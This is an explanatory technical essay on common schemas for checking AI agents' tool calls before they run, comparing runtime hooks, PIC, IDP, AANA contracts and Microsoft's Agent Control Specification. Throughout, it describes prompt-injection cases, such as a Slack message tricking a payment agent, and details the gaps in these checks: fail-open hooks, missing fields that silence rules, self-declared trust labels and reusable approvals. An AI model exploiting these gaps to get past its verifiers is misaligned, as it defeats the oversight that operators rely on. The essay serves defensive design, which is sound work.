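# Portable schemas for the actions AI agents propose

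## Why a safety check written for one agent runtime rarely works in another

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on the model's output, for example by sending an email, moving money or editing a file. This software, called the agent runtime, calls the model, passes on the actions it requests and returns the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a runtime, and the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, provides another. Models make mistakes and outsiders can trick them, so some organisations place a separate program, called a verifier, between the request and the action. The verifier reads a description of the proposed action and returns a verdict such as allow, deny or ask a human.

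Each runtime describes actions in its own way, so a verifier built for one usually fails on another. Several developers have therefore proposed a common schema, a machine-readable definition of which fields a record must have and what values they may take. They disagree about what the record should contain.

### One tool call, from output to side effect

Suppose an employee asks an agent to put a quarterly report on the company's website, which the company generates from files in an online repository. The runtime sends the model the employee's request, a list of tools and a schema for each tool's arguments. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. The report leaves the company only when the runtime parses the tool call, finds the function and runs it. The runtime then adds the function's result to the text the model reads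 next, and the process repeats.

Developers can insert a check at several places on this path. Microsoft's announcement of its Agent Control Specification lists eight interception points, where the runtime pauses and consults a verifier. They run from the agent's startup to its shutdown and include the moments before and after each model call and each tool call. For an action with consequences, the point just before the tool call matters most, because the arguments are final and nothing has happened yet. Checks elsewhere can miss the action. OpenAI warns that the Agents SDK by default runs input guardrails, its checks on the user's request, alongside the model, so the model may already have run tools when a guardrail triggers. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that guardrails around the model do not cover the data an agent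 exchanges with its tools. AWS has developers close this gap with hooks, code that the runtime calls at an interception point.

The check also has to sit outside the model. In a prompt injection attack, a web page or document that the agent reads contains instructions planted by an attacker, and the model may follow them. A written rule in the model's instructions gives weak protection because, as Microsoft points out, it sits in the same stream of text as the attacker's words. A hook is ordinary code, so planted text can change what the model requests but not whether the check runs. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a live test of such a check, with a $5,000 bounty. Attackers manipulated the model successfully 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Uchibeke works for APort, the company behind the check, and the test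 comp
ares a strict rule with a lax one, so the difference reflects the rule at least as much as the position of the check.

If a verifier crashes, times out or receives data it cannot read, the runtime can either block the action (fail closed) or let it proceed (fail open). A verifier may also need to check that nobody altered a record in transit. A hash, which is a short string computed from the data, helps with this because changing even one byte gives a different string. A digital signature also identifies the person or organisation that signed the data. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the contents are true. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport, a credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, includes both.

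### The same publication in three runtimes

Wang (2026) observes in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* that the same outbound publication can appear as a shell command in a coding agent, a tool call in an SDK, or a change of session state on a hosted platform.

In Claude Code, the model might request `git push origin main`, a command that uploads the latest files to a repository. Developers can register a hook for the `PreToolUse` event, which fires before a tool call. The hook receives a record with the session ID, the working directory, the tool name (`Bash`) and the whole command as one string. The string does not include the destination address, because `origin` is a nickname for an address stored in a configuration file. It also omits the list of files, the account the upload will use and whether the repository is public. A verifier on the same machine could look up some of this, but it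 would still have to interpret the command language, in which a single line can chain several commands or hide one inside a variable. Anthropic describes its own pattern filter for such commands as best-effort and tells developers to enforce hard rules through Claude Code's permission system instead.

In the Agents SDK, a developer might have written a function for publishing files, which the model would request with a call like `publish_file(repository="acme/site", path="q3-report.md")`. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a tool guardrail can inspect these arguments, and a developer can also mark the function as needing approval. If approval is needed, the run pauses before the function executes, and the application receives the pending call and a saved state from which to resume. The verifier can then read the repository and path as separate fields without parsing. But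 the call contains only the fields the developer defined, so if the function's code sets the account, the account doesn't appear in the call. A tool guardrail also covers only the functions it is attached to, so a second publishing function without one goes unchecked.

The third form is used by services such as Anthropic's Managed Agents, where Anthropic's platform runs the loop and the customer's program follows a stream of events. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, when a tool call needs confirmation, the session emits the call, goes idle with the reason `requires_action`, and resumes once the customer sends a confirmation. A verifier in the customer's program receives the tool's name, its input and the outcome of the platform's own permission check.

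A permission setting determines whether that verifier can still stop the publication. Anthropic's *Permission policies* lists `always_allow` as the default for the platform's built-in tools, which include a shell. The default is `always_ask` for tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside services. With these defaults, the agent can push the report from the built-in shell without a pause, but the same upload through an MCP connection to the repository host pauses for approval. The policies don't cover custom tools, because those run in the customer's own application.

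Wang lists facts that a reviewer needs about such an action but may not find in a bare call, including who can see the destination, who owns it, whether the agent used a company or a personal account, whether the payload is sensitive and whether anyone can reverse the action. Even a simple rule like "never publish internal files to a public site" requires at least the file's label and the site's visibility, and none of the three records above is certain to contain either.

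### Hooks that differ in detail

Developers who rely on each framework's own hooks end up rewriting the same rule for each one. Uchibeke's integrations attach one check at `before_tool_call` in OpenClaw, `beforeShellExecution` in Cursor, `PreToolUse` in Claude Code and `on_tool_start` in LangChain. The site Agentic Software Engineering shows one rule against the deletion command `rm -rf` set up separately for three coding agents.

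Runtimes differ in more than the names they use. Schalk Neethling's *Writing Cross-Platform Hooks for AI Coding Agents* compares the records that Claude Code and Cursor produce for the same shell command, and shows that each puts the command text in a different place. The table adds GitHub's Copilot CLI and what happens after a crash, based on documentation from Anthropic and GitHub and on Cursor's *Third Party Hooks*.

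| Runtime | Event before a shell command | Location of the command | Default result if the hook crashes with exit code 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `PreToolUse` | `tool_input.command` | The call goes ahead |
| Copilot CLI | `preToolUse` | inside `toolArgs` | The call is denied |
| Cursor | `beforeShellExecution` | `command` | The call goes ahead |

A verifier that looks for `tool_input.command` finds nothing in Cursor's native record. If it crashes as a result, Cursor runs the command anyway. Copilot CLI denies a call when a command hook crashes, but if the hook times out, the call continues to the normal permission checks. In Claude Code, setting `onFailure: "block"` makes command and HTTP hooks block the call after either a crash or a timeout, but the developer has to know to add it.

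This problem is arguably shrinking without any standard. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agent Hook Convergence* (2026) finds that five coding agents independently arrived at nearly the same design, in which a hook receives a JSON record and returns an exit code. Cursor now loads hooks written for Claude Code and translates their event names, tool names and responses. Copilot also accepts Claude-style event names. This may be enough for a team that uses only coding agents and only needs to block a few shell commands.

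The translation is incomplete, though. Cursor has no equivalent for Claude Code's `PermissionRequest` event or its `Glob` tool, and it maps both `Edit` and `Write` to `Write`, so a rule that permits edits but forbids new files loses the distinction it depends on. Microsoft's *Configure agent hooks in Visual Studio Code* cautions that sharing a hook file "does not establish runtime compatibility". One bug report, *Cursor-agent (Windows): imported Claude Code hooks are composed as PowerShell*, describes imported hooks that all failed with a syntax error and blocked every tool call. In another forum thread, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, extra bytes at the start of the input broke the parsing on Windows, and the checks silently let commands through. These are single reports about one product, but they show imported checks failing in opposite ways. The translation also doesn't cover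 the SDK function or the hosted session.

### What a policy engine leaves open

A team could also move the rule out of the hook and into a policy engine, a general program that applies written rules to structured input. Open Policy Agent, whose rule language is Rego, and Cedar are established examples. The team could write the publication rule once in Rego and always get the same answer for the same input.

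But a developer still has to call the engine at the right moment, before the upload, with an input that includes the file's label and the site's visibility. The developer also has to enforce the verdict, and the way to do that depends on the runtime. In Claude Code, a denial can be exit code 2. In the Agents SDK, the application rejects the pending call, and in Managed Agents, it sends a confirmation event with the result `deny`. Microsoft likewise notes that policy engines have no model of an agent's loop, so they don't specify when to call them, what state to collect or how to enforce the answer.

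Errors in the input are easy to overlook. A Rego condition that refers to a missing field does not hold, so a rule that denies publication when `visibility` equals `public` has no effect if the integration omits `visibility`. Some rules also depend on what the agent did earlier. In Microsoft's example, an agent's access token for the chat service Slack is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. An engine can apply such a rule only if another component has recorded what the agent read.

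### What a common format would save

Connecting six runtimes directly to five verifiers takes 6 × 5 = 30 integrations. With a common format, each runtime needs one adapter to translate its native events into the format, and each verifier needs one piece of code to read it, for a total of 6 + 5 = 11. A seventh runtime would need five more direct integrations, or one adapter with the format. The format helps less when there are few runtimes or verifiers. Two runtimes and two verifiers need four pieces of code either way, while six runtimes and one verifier need six direct integrations or seven pieces of code with the format.

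Small adapters of this kind already exist. pivanov's *Capability Matrix* documents one that reduces the hooks of Claude, Cursor and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to five shared events. It combines four Cursor events into a single `PreToolUse`. Adapters take different amounts of work, which the arithmetic does not reflect. Renaming a field takes minutes, but finding out whether `origin` points to a public repository requires reading a configuration file and querying the host.

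The figure of 11 also assumes that the format preserves every fact the verifiers need. GitHub's own translation can lose such a fact. For Claude-style hooks, Copilot reports both `bash` and `powershell` commands under the tool name `Bash`. The two languages express the same deletion differently, and a verifier cannot tell from the shared name which language to parse. When a format drops a fact that a verifier needs, developers go back to the runtimes to get it. If two of the five verifiers each needed a missing fact from all six runtimes, developers would need 12 direct integrations in addition to the 11, for a total of 23.

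Developers disagree about which record to standardize so that a safety check can work across runtimes. Provenance and Intent Contracts standardizes the agent's proposal, in which the agent justifies the action it wants to take. Agent Control Specification instead standardizes the input the runtime gives to a policy, so the software running the agent supplies the facts. A third candidate is the evidence attached to an action, which Wang's Proof-Carrying Agent Actions collects in a certificate that reviewers can still check after the runtime has changed.

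## The view that the agent should justify each action in a standard contract

An agent that pays a company's bills is about to call `payments_send` with the amount 500. It may have read a genuine invoice, or it may have read a Slack message from a stranger who wants $500. The tool call is identical in both cases, so a hook that receives only the call cannot distinguish them. A limit on payment size would not distinguish them either, because an ordinary bill may also be $500. Supporters of a standard contract want the agent to write down what led it to act, in a fixed format, before the tool runs.

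The main example is Provenance and Intent Contracts (PIC), an open-source project that Fabio Marcello Salvadori started in January 2026. Under PIC, the agent sends its justification with the tool call, in a structured record called an action proposal. A verifier blocks the call if the proposal doesn't adequately support it.

### Why supporters want reasons before actions

PIC Standard (2026), the project's README, calls the problem a "causal gap". Untrusted text can lead an agent to make a payment, export data or change a server, and nothing in the tool call connects the action to the text. A later description in PIC Standard describes the protocol as one that "forces AI agents to prove every important action before it happens".

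Requiring the agent to justify each action shifts the burden of proof to the agent. Someone writing an ordinary rule has to foresee which actions are bad. Here, the rule writer only decides what counts as good support, and the verifier blocks every serious action that lacks it, including actions nobody foresaw. The requirement also makes attacks harder. To get the payment through, whoever wrote the Slack message has to persuade the model to request it and also get past the verifier. That takes something the company trusts, such as an approval signed with the finance director's key, which the model doesn't have.

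The project also contrasts its check with permission rules and with receipts, which are signed records of a decision or its outcome. A permission rule determines whether an agent may use the payment tool. A PIC verifier, according to PIC Standard, checks whether evidence justifies the specific call, and does so before the side effect. A receipt for an action that has already run can help investigators, but it can't recover the $500.

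A second argument concerns accountability. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, points out that an access token shows what an agent may do, but no existing standard records why the agent thinks it should do it. After a bad payment, investigators have logs of what happened but must reconstruct the reasons. If the agent has to state its reasons before it acts, nobody can rewrite them to suit the outcome. Sato adds that stated reasons allow finer rules. A company might accept a payment that a manager ordered but want a person to review one that the agent chose to make on its own. A rule based only on the agent's identity and the type of action can't distinguish the two.

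Another argument for this view is portability, because when the agent writes the proposal, the record can have the same fields whatever runtime carries it. In PIC's integration with LangGraph, a library for building agents, the proposal travels inside the tool call's own arguments, under the name `__pic`. PIC also has an integration for MCP tools and an HTTP service for programs in other languages. According to the changelog in Safety's *Pic-standard*, the command-line tool and the LangGraph and MCP integrations have shared a single verification function since v0.6.1, so a correction to it reaches all three.

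The support for PIC so far is mostly argument. The README includes demonstrations for LangGraph and MCP in which the verifier blocks a payment with untrusted provenance and allows one with trusted provenance. These demonstrations show that the code applies its rule, but they don't measure how often an attacker could get a bad payment through or how often the verifier would block a good one.

### A proposal for the $500 payment

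The record below illustrates a proposal that passes. Its field names follow the README. The signature is a placeholder, and the evidence entry omits a field that names the signature algorithm.

```json
{
  "protocol": "PIC/1.0",
  "intent": "Pay invoice 123",
  "impact": "money",
  "provenance": [
    {"id": "approval_123", "trust": "untrusted", "source": "billing"}
  ],
  "claims": [
    {"text": "Finance approved $500 for invoice 123",
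     "evidence": ["approval_123"]}
  ],
  "evidence": [
    {"id": "approval_123", "type": "sig",
     "payload": "Approved: $500 for invoice 123",
     "signature": "(signature goes here)",
     "key_id": "cfo_key_v2"}
  ],
  "action": {"tool": "payments_send", "args": {"amount": 500}}
}
```

The `intent` field holds the action's stated purpose in ordinary words. It helps human readers, but PIC's central rule does not depend on it.

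The `impact` field holds an impact class, a label for the kind of harm the action could do. The classes include `money`, `privacy`, `irreversible` and `compute`. PIC treats the first three as high-impact, so whether the agent has to supply trusted support depends on this label.

Under `provenance`, the agent lists the inputs that influenced its decision and how much each one is trusted. The example has one input, an approval from the billing system, which starts out as `untrusted`. A real agent would often list several, such as the invoice, the approval and the employee's request.

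A claim is a statement offered to justify the action. Each entry in `claims` contains the statement and the IDs of the evidence that supports it. The `evidence` list holds the items that the verifier can check, in this case a signed approval. The claim, the evidence and the provenance list share the ID `approval_123`, which links the claim to the evidence and the evidence to the input it supports.

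Finally, `action` repeats the tool call, so that the verifier can compare the justified action with the one the runtime is about to run.

These names have been fairly stable. The README, which dates from February 2026 and v0.4.1, lists the same six fields as the project's description of v0.8.0. The latest documented release is v0.8.1.1, of 11 May 2026. In OpenSSF's *pic-standard*, last updated on 22 June 2026, Salvadori assesses the project against the criteria of the Open Source Security Foundation. Salvadori reports that v0.8.1 gives the same verdicts on existing proposals as v0.8.0, and lists v0.8.2, v0.9.0 and v1.0.0 as future releases. The label `PIC/1.0` in each proposal refers to the proposal's format, not to the software, which has not reached version 1.0.

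### From schema check to tool match

PIC's central rule is that at least one claim in a high-impact proposal must cite evidence from trusted provenance. The verifier evaluates the example in five steps.

1. **Schema check.** The verifier compares the proposal with PIC's schema. A missing field, an unknown impact class or a list in the wrong place ends the process, and the runtime blocks the call. The verifier also rejects proposals larger than 64 KB and lists with more than 64 items, so that an attacker cannot tie it up with enormous records.
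2. **Evidence check.** The verifier tests each item in the `evidence` list. In the example, it confirms that the holder of the finance director's key signed the words in `payload`.
3. **Trust upgrade.** The approval has passed, so the verifier changes the trust of the matching provenance entry from `untrusted` to `trusted`. It makes this change in its own memory and leaves the agent's record as it was.
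4. **Rule check.** The payment is high-impact, and its one claim cites `approval_123`, which is now trusted. The proposal satisfies the rule.
5. **Tool match.** The verifier compares `action.tool` with the name of the tool the runtime is about to call. Both are `payments_send`, so the payment goes ahead.

The verifier has to check the evidence before it applies the rule. In the reverse order, which the self-assessment at OpenSSF gives, the example would fail because the approval would still be untrusted when the verifier applied the rule. The README and the changelog in Safety both put the evidence first. According to the changelog, since v0.7.5 the shared function decides whether to trust every input before it applies the rule.

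Developers also have to turn on the evidence check, which on the command line requires adding `--verify-evidence`. Otherwise, the verifier skips the second and third steps and relies on the trust labels already in the proposal.

The verifier confirms that a claim cites a trusted item, but it doesn't check whether the item supports the claim. If the finance director signed an approval for $50 and the agent cited it for a claim about $500, the signature would be valid and the proposal would still satisfy the rule. Catching this would require a check that compares the amount in the approval with the amount in the tool call.

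### Files, signatures and the keyring

PIC supports two types of evidence. The simpler one, `hash`, points to a file. If the billing system had saved the invoice as a text file, the agent could refer to that file and give its expected SHA-256 hash. The verifier would then open the file, compute its hash and block the payment if the hashes didn't match.

The file must be inside a directory the operator has chosen, and the verifier refuses paths that lead out of it, so a proposal can't point the verifier at, say, the server's password file. By default, the verifier also refuses files above 5 MB. But if the agent can write to the evidence directory, an attacker could get it to save a forged invoice there and cite the forgery with a correct hash. The reliability of hash evidence therefore depends on how well the operator controls who can put files in the directory.

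The other type, `sig`, carries a signed statement, so the signer can approve a payment without handing over the underlying document. The entry contains the statement in `payload`, the signature, and a `key_id` that names the key. PIC uses Ed25519, a common signature method. Even an extra space in the statement makes the signature invalid, so the program that prepares the statement has to reproduce it exactly. Version 0.8.0 added rules for writing the same data as the same bytes, but its signature check does not use them yet.

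A valid signature means little unless the verifier knows whose key made it. If the proposal could include its own public key, an attacker could invent a finance director, sign an approval and attach the matching key. PIC prevents this by keeping trusted keys in a keyring, a local file separate from the proposal. The agent can name `cfo_key_v2`, but the verifier takes the key itself from the keyring. The verifier does not trust a key whose name is not in the file, and if the operator has not set up a keyring, it trusts no signers.

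Operators can give a key an expiry date or add it to a list of revoked keys. To replace its finance director's key, for example, a company adds `cfo_key_v2`, starts signing with it and revokes `cfo_key_v1`. In a demonstration in FOSS United's *PIC Standard*, an operator switches to another organisation's keyring by changing one setting, without editing any code. Developers can also connect the verifier to a key-management service. Configurable keys help portability because two companies can run the same verifier and still trust different people.

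The keyring does not protect against an attacker who steals the finance director's key or tricks the director into signing. The self-assessment at OpenSSF lists protection against compromised signers among the things PIC does not provide. PIC also does not check who the user is, set an agent's general permissions or isolate the tools while they run. A company that adopts PIC needs other software for all of these.

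### Two proposals that fail

In the first failure, the agent acts on the Slack message. It requests the same tool with the same amount, but it has no approval to cite. The changed part of the proposal might look like this, with no `evidence` list at all:

```json
"provenance": [
  {"id": "slack_msg_9", "trust": "untrusted", "source": "slack"}
],
"claims": [
  {"text": "Invoice 123 is due today", "evidence": ["slack_msg_9"]}
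]
```

The record has the right shape, so it passes the schema check. The verifier then finds no evidence to test, so it upgrades nothing. Because the only claim rests on an untrusted message, the proposal fails the rule check with the error `PIC_VERIFIER_FAILED`, and the payment tool never runs. This depends on the agent marking the message as untrusted. By default, PIC accepts an unsupported `trusted` label with only a warning. A strict mode added in v0.7.5 resets all such labels before the checks begin.

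In the second failure, the agent has the signed approval and attaches the passing proposal from above, but to a call for a different tool:

```json
{
  "name": "customers_export",
  "args": {
    "format": "csv",
    "__pic": "(the passing proposal for payments_send)"
  }
}
```

Suppose every item in a proposal is valid and the rule check succeeds, but the proposal justifies `payments_send` and the runtime is about to call `customers_export`. The verifier returns `PIC_TOOL_BINDING_MISMATCH`, and the customer list is not exported. Without this step, an agent could use one valid approval to call any tool it can reach.

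It is less clear whether PIC catches a change in the amount. If the agent attaches the $500 proposal to a `payments_send` call for $5,000, the call passes the comparison of tool names described in the README. The self-assessment states that the verifier also rejects arguments outside those in the proposal, but the same page lists validating tool inputs as a non-goal of PIC. A team that wants to guard payments with PIC should test this case first.

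### Recording reasons and confidence at every step

The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) puts more weight on the agent's reasoning. Sato, of the company MyAuberge, published its fourth revision on 10 June 2026 as an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expires on 10 December 2026 unless Sato renews it. Its header lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, which is what Sato hopes for and doesn't imply IETF approval.

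Under the draft, the agent submits a declaration in the same request as the action. A Governing Enforcement Component, which acts as verifier, gatekeeper and record-keeper, rejects any request that arrives without one. It writes the declaration to a log that reveals tampering, applies the company's rules in the policy language Cedar, and only then lets the action run. For the $500 payment, the central part of the declaration could look like this illustration:

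```json
{
  "requested_action": "Action::\"ProcessPayment\"",
  "declared_goal": {
    "goal_id": "(unique ID)",
    "description": "Settle supplier invoice 123"
  },
  "reasoning_basis": {
    "type": "INFERENCE",
    "description": "The invoice is due and matches an open order"
  },
  "confidence_level": 0.85,
  "hem_urgency": "RECOMMENDED"
}
```

A full declaration has eleven required fields. The fields omitted here identify the declaration, the session, the object the agent wants to change and the agent's authorisation, and give the time and step number.

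Sato defines six types of reasoning. `RULE_BASED` means that the agent followed a set procedure, `INSTRUCTION` that a person or a more senior agent told it to act, and `INFERENCE` that it used its own judgement. An agent uses `UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION` when it is only gathering information and `MISSION_STAGE` when it is moving a larger task to its next stage. `RETRY_CONTINUATION` covers a second attempt after a denial, for which the agent has to explain what failed, what has changed and why the new attempt should succeed. Sato expects this requirement to also reduce computing costs, because agents that receive a refusal with no explanation tend to repeat the same action.

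A company could use these types to allow instructed payments and send inferred ones to a person. The agent can also request a human decision by setting `hem_urgency` to `REQUIRED`, which makes the action wait for that decision even when the company's rules would permit it.

Nearly all of this information comes from the agent, which is the weak point. The draft states that nobody independently verifies the confidence level. An agent deceived by the Slack message could mistakenly declare `INSTRUCTION` with a confidence of 0.95. Recording the reason first prevents later changes to it but doesn't ensure that it is correct. The enforcement component does compute some facts itself, such as how often it has already refused the same action in the session, and the draft forbids it to accept that number from the agent. After the action, it also compares what the agent declared with what the agent did,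 and calls in a person if they differ. That comparison wouldn't catch a fraudulent payment that the agent declared and then made.

IDP is stricter than PIC about reuse. Each declaration needs a unique ID, which the enforcement component checks, and a step number that rises through the session, so an agent can't submit the same declaration twice. PIC's example proposal contains nothing comparable. According to the changelog in Safety, the rules on how long a signed approval stays fresh were still in draft in v0.8.0. Until they are final, a payment system needs its own protection against paying twice on one approval.

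### A contract about authorisation

AANA's *Agent Action Contract v1* requires less explanation from the agent. AANA is a control layer that checks tool calls before they run, and its contract has seven required fields. The table shows their values for the $500 payment when someone has requested it but nobody has confirmed that person's identity.

| Required field | Meaning | Illustrative value |
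|---|---|---|
| `tool_name` | The exact function the agent intends to call | `payments_send` |
| `tool_category` | The kind of consequence: public read, private read, write or unknown | `write` |
| `authorization_state` | The strongest authorisation verified so far | `user_claimed` |
| `evidence_refs` | References to supporting records | `["invoice:123"]` |
| `risk_domain` | The area of activity, from a list of 14 values | `finance` |
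| `proposed_arguments` | The arguments for the tool | `{"amount": 500}` |
| `recommended_route` | The runtime's own suggestion for a verdict | `accept` |

In AANA's published example, an email with the same category and authorisation gets the verdict `ask`, so the payment should too. The runtime's suggestion of `accept` doesn't change this, because the stricter of the two verdicts applies. The other possible verdicts are `defer`, which sends the call for review or better evidence, and `refuse`.

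The result depends mainly on `authorization_state`, which has five levels: `none`, `user_claimed`, `authenticated`, `validated` and `confirmed`. Logging in raises the state to `authenticated`, which is enough to read private data. Checking the account, its owner or the relevant policy raises it to `validated`. For a consequential write such as a payment, the user should also explicitly confirm the action. These checks catch a stranger's Slack message as long as the runtime does not treat the stranger as an authorised user. They would not catch a forged invoice that fools the company's own employee, because the employee would confirm the payment. PIC could stop that payment if finance signs an approval only after checking the invoice against an order.

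AANA also differs from PIC in who writes the record. In AANA, the agent proposes a tool call and the runtime then produces the contract. The agent therefore does not have to explain its action and has less chance to describe it favourably. But each runtime needs code to check whether a user has logged in, who owns an account and whether somebody has confirmed the payment.

### Where the contracts overlap

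The three designs have less in common than their shared purpose suggests. This table shows how each one covers the four kinds of information that the agent should provide under PIC.

| Information | PIC | IDP | AANA contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | `intent`, in free text | `declared_goal`, with the reasons in `reasoning_basis` | `user_intent`, optional |
| Impact | `impact`, a class of harm | No field | `tool_category` and `risk_domain` |
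| Provenance | `provenance`, with a trust label for each input | Partly: the type of reasoning and optional links to earlier events | Partly: the source and trust tier in a structured evidence reference |
| Claims | `claims`, linked to evidence by ID | No separate claims, and no evidence behind the stated reasons | No field |

Only PIC specifies all four, and only PIC links a particular statement to its evidence. IDP has the fullest account of why the agent acted, but a verifier can test little of it. In the AANA contract, an evidence reference may be a bare string such as `draft_id:123`, though AANA recommends that production systems use structured references that include a trust tier, a source and how fresh the information is.

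Similar fields also mean different things. PIC's `money` is a type of harm, whereas AANA's `finance` is an area of work. Reading a bank balance belongs to `finance` but moves no money, and in PIC it would more naturally count as `privacy`. An adapter from AANA to PIC would therefore need to check the tool as well as the domain. An adapter from IDP would need even more information, because an IDP declaration contains neither an impact class nor evidence, and PIC's verdict on a payment depends on both.

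## The view that the runtime should supply the facts to a common policy layer

AANA already moves some of the writing from the agent to the runtime, which fills in the contract after the agent proposes a call. Other developers would have the agent only request a tool, with no explanation. The runtime would supply facts it has observed, such as the call's arguments, the user's identity and the documents the agent has opened, and the decision would come from applying the company's policy to those facts.

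The main example is the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which Microsoft released as open source on 2 June 2026. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) proposes it as the equivalent of MCP for safety controls. Three papers from early 2026 develop the same view in different ways. AARM keeps a history of the session, the Open Agent Passport signs every decision, and Faramesh converts each action to a standard form before evaluating it.

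### Why leave the agent's explanation out

An explanation is only as reliable as the model that writes it, and a prompt injection attack takes control of that model. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) places the check just before the tool call. By then, the attacker may already control the model and any justification it writes. An agent misled by the stranger's Slack message will explain that the $500 is due. PIC requires evidence for such a claim, but the agent still chooses the impact class and lists the inputs.

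The runtime ran the earlier tool calls, so it doesn't have to ask the agent what happened. This matters when an action is dangerous only because of something the agent has already read, which the agent might leave out of its justification.

Models also word the same request differently from one run to the next. Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that a policy based on this wording can give different verdicts on the same action. A policy based only on structured facts avoids the problem, and investigators can later repeat the decision from the same facts.

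There is also an organisational argument for this view. Microsoft describes customers whose rules were spread across prompts, application code and framework hooks, so a security team had no single place to write or audit them. If the runtime supplies the facts, that team can change a rule without changing the agent, and the agent never has to support a new format.

### What Agent Control Specification defines

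ACS calls the program that consults it the host. This is usually the agent runtime or code attached to it. At each interception point, the host sends the current facts, and ACS evaluates the company's policy against them and returns a verdict, which the host enforces. The table lists the eight interception points, with an example check for each, using an agent that handles email.

| Interception point | When the host calls ACS | Illustrative check |
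|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session starts | Refuse to start with a personal email account |
| `input` | Once the user's request is ready | Warn if the request contains a card number |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives text | Remove passwords from the text |
| `post_model_call` | After the model responds | Warn if the response requests hundreds of emails |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Deny an email to an outsider |
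| `post_tool_call` | When the tool's result arrives | Hide account numbers in a search result |
| `output` | Before the final answer leaves the agent | Remove internal comments |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Record how many emails the agent sent |

The launch post lists only five checkpoints, covering input, model, state, tool execution and output, but the announcement and the reference page, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, both list these eight. According to the reference page, ACS is in public preview and details may change.

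ACS gives the policy an input with five parts:

- `intervention_point` is the name of the interception point.
- `policy_target` holds the specific thing under review, such as a tool's arguments or the final answer.
- `snapshot` holds everything else the host has chosen to pass on. Microsoft suggests the user's roles, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data and the approval status, among other things.
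- `annotations` holds results from classifiers, from other language models acting as judges, or from outside services, which ACS consults before it runs the policy.
- `tool` describes the tool, including its security labels and its clearance, which marks the data it may handle.

None of the five parts is a field for the agent's purpose or reasons.

A file called the manifest connects these facts to the rules. It names the policies, assigns them to interception points, and lists the tools and any classifiers. Other blocks hold the version number, free-form metadata and the settings for human approval. A manifest can inherit from others through the `extends` block, so a company could keep its general rules in one file and let each team add its own. Policies can be written in Rego or Cedar, or the host can connect a different engine.

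ACS keeps no memory between calls. If a policy depends on whether the agent opened a confidential file ten minutes ago, the host has to record this and include it in every later snapshot. The benefit is that the same snapshot, manifest and annotations always produce the same verdict. A language model acting as a judge may return different annotations for the same input, so adding one makes verdicts less predictable.

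### An email agent that may not write to outsiders

Microsoft demonstrates ACS with an agent that may email colleagues but not external recipients. Suppose the agent calls `send_email` to email a buyer at another firm. The host pauses before the tool runs and passes ACS a snapshot containing only the call's ID, the tool name and the arguments.

The manifest tells ACS where to look. The path `$.tool_call.args` locates the arguments that the policy will judge, and `$.tool_call.name` locates the tool name. ACS finds `send_email` in the manifest's list of tools, where it has the clearance `internal`, and builds an input like this:

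```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": {"to": "buyer@other-firm.example"}
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "tool_call": {
      "id": "t1",
      "name": "send_email",
      "args": {"to": "buyer@other-firm.example"}
    }
  },
  "annotations": {},
  "tool": {"name": "send_email", "clearance": ["internal"]}
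}
```

ACS then runs the Rego policy that the manifest assigns to `pre_tool_call`. A minimal version, written here as an illustration, could be:

```rego
package email_agent

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@company.example")
}
```

The buyer's address has the wrong ending, so the verdict is `deny` and the host does not send the email. Microsoft's code runs the check with the same manifest from a Python program and a Node program, and both should return the same denial. Microsoft also tests its SDKs in other languages for consistent results.

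How well this works depends on the details of the tool. The illustrative rule checks only the `to` argument, so an outsider in a `cc` argument would still receive the message. The manifest also applies the policy to every tool call, so if the agent also had a calendar tool, the rule would block it until someone added an exception.

The rule distinguishes only between outsiders and colleagues. To stop the agent from emailing a confidential file to a colleague who shouldn't see it, the host would have to track what the agent has read. ACS supports this by letting the host attach labels to the data the agent has seen. The manifest gives each tool a clearance, and the policy compares the labels with that clearance.

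### Verdicts and errors

ACS has five verdicts. `allow` lets the action go ahead, and `warn` does too, but the host records or displays a warning. `deny` requires the host to block the action. `escalate` requires the host to send it to a person or an approval system, and to block it if neither is available. With `transform`, ACS returns an altered version, such as an email with the account numbers removed, which the host uses instead. The announcement listed only the first four and treated redaction as a separate effect.

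If ACS itself fails, for example because it cannot run the policy, it returns `deny` with a reserved error code and alters nothing. This is stricter than the default in Claude Code or Cursor, where a crashed hook lets the call through. But this safeguard covers only failures that ACS can detect. If the host omits the label on a confidential file, ACS reports no error, and the missing field can disable a rule, as it can in plain Rego.

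Microsoft has published no measurement of how many attacks ACS stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. The launch material instead contains endorsements from customers such as KPMG and partners such as IBM and CrewAI. Several of these partners sell products that work with ACS, and Microsoft sells Foundry, its platform for building agents.

### AARM: judging an action by the session before it

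ACS leaves the session's history to the host. Errico's specification, Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), makes the collection of this history a requirement. Errico starts from a rule that the context after each action consists of the previous context, the new action, its output and some signals derived from them:

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

Here C stands for the context, a for the action, o for the output and δ for the derived signals. These signals include the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, the people and accounts involved, and the distance between the current action and the user's original request.

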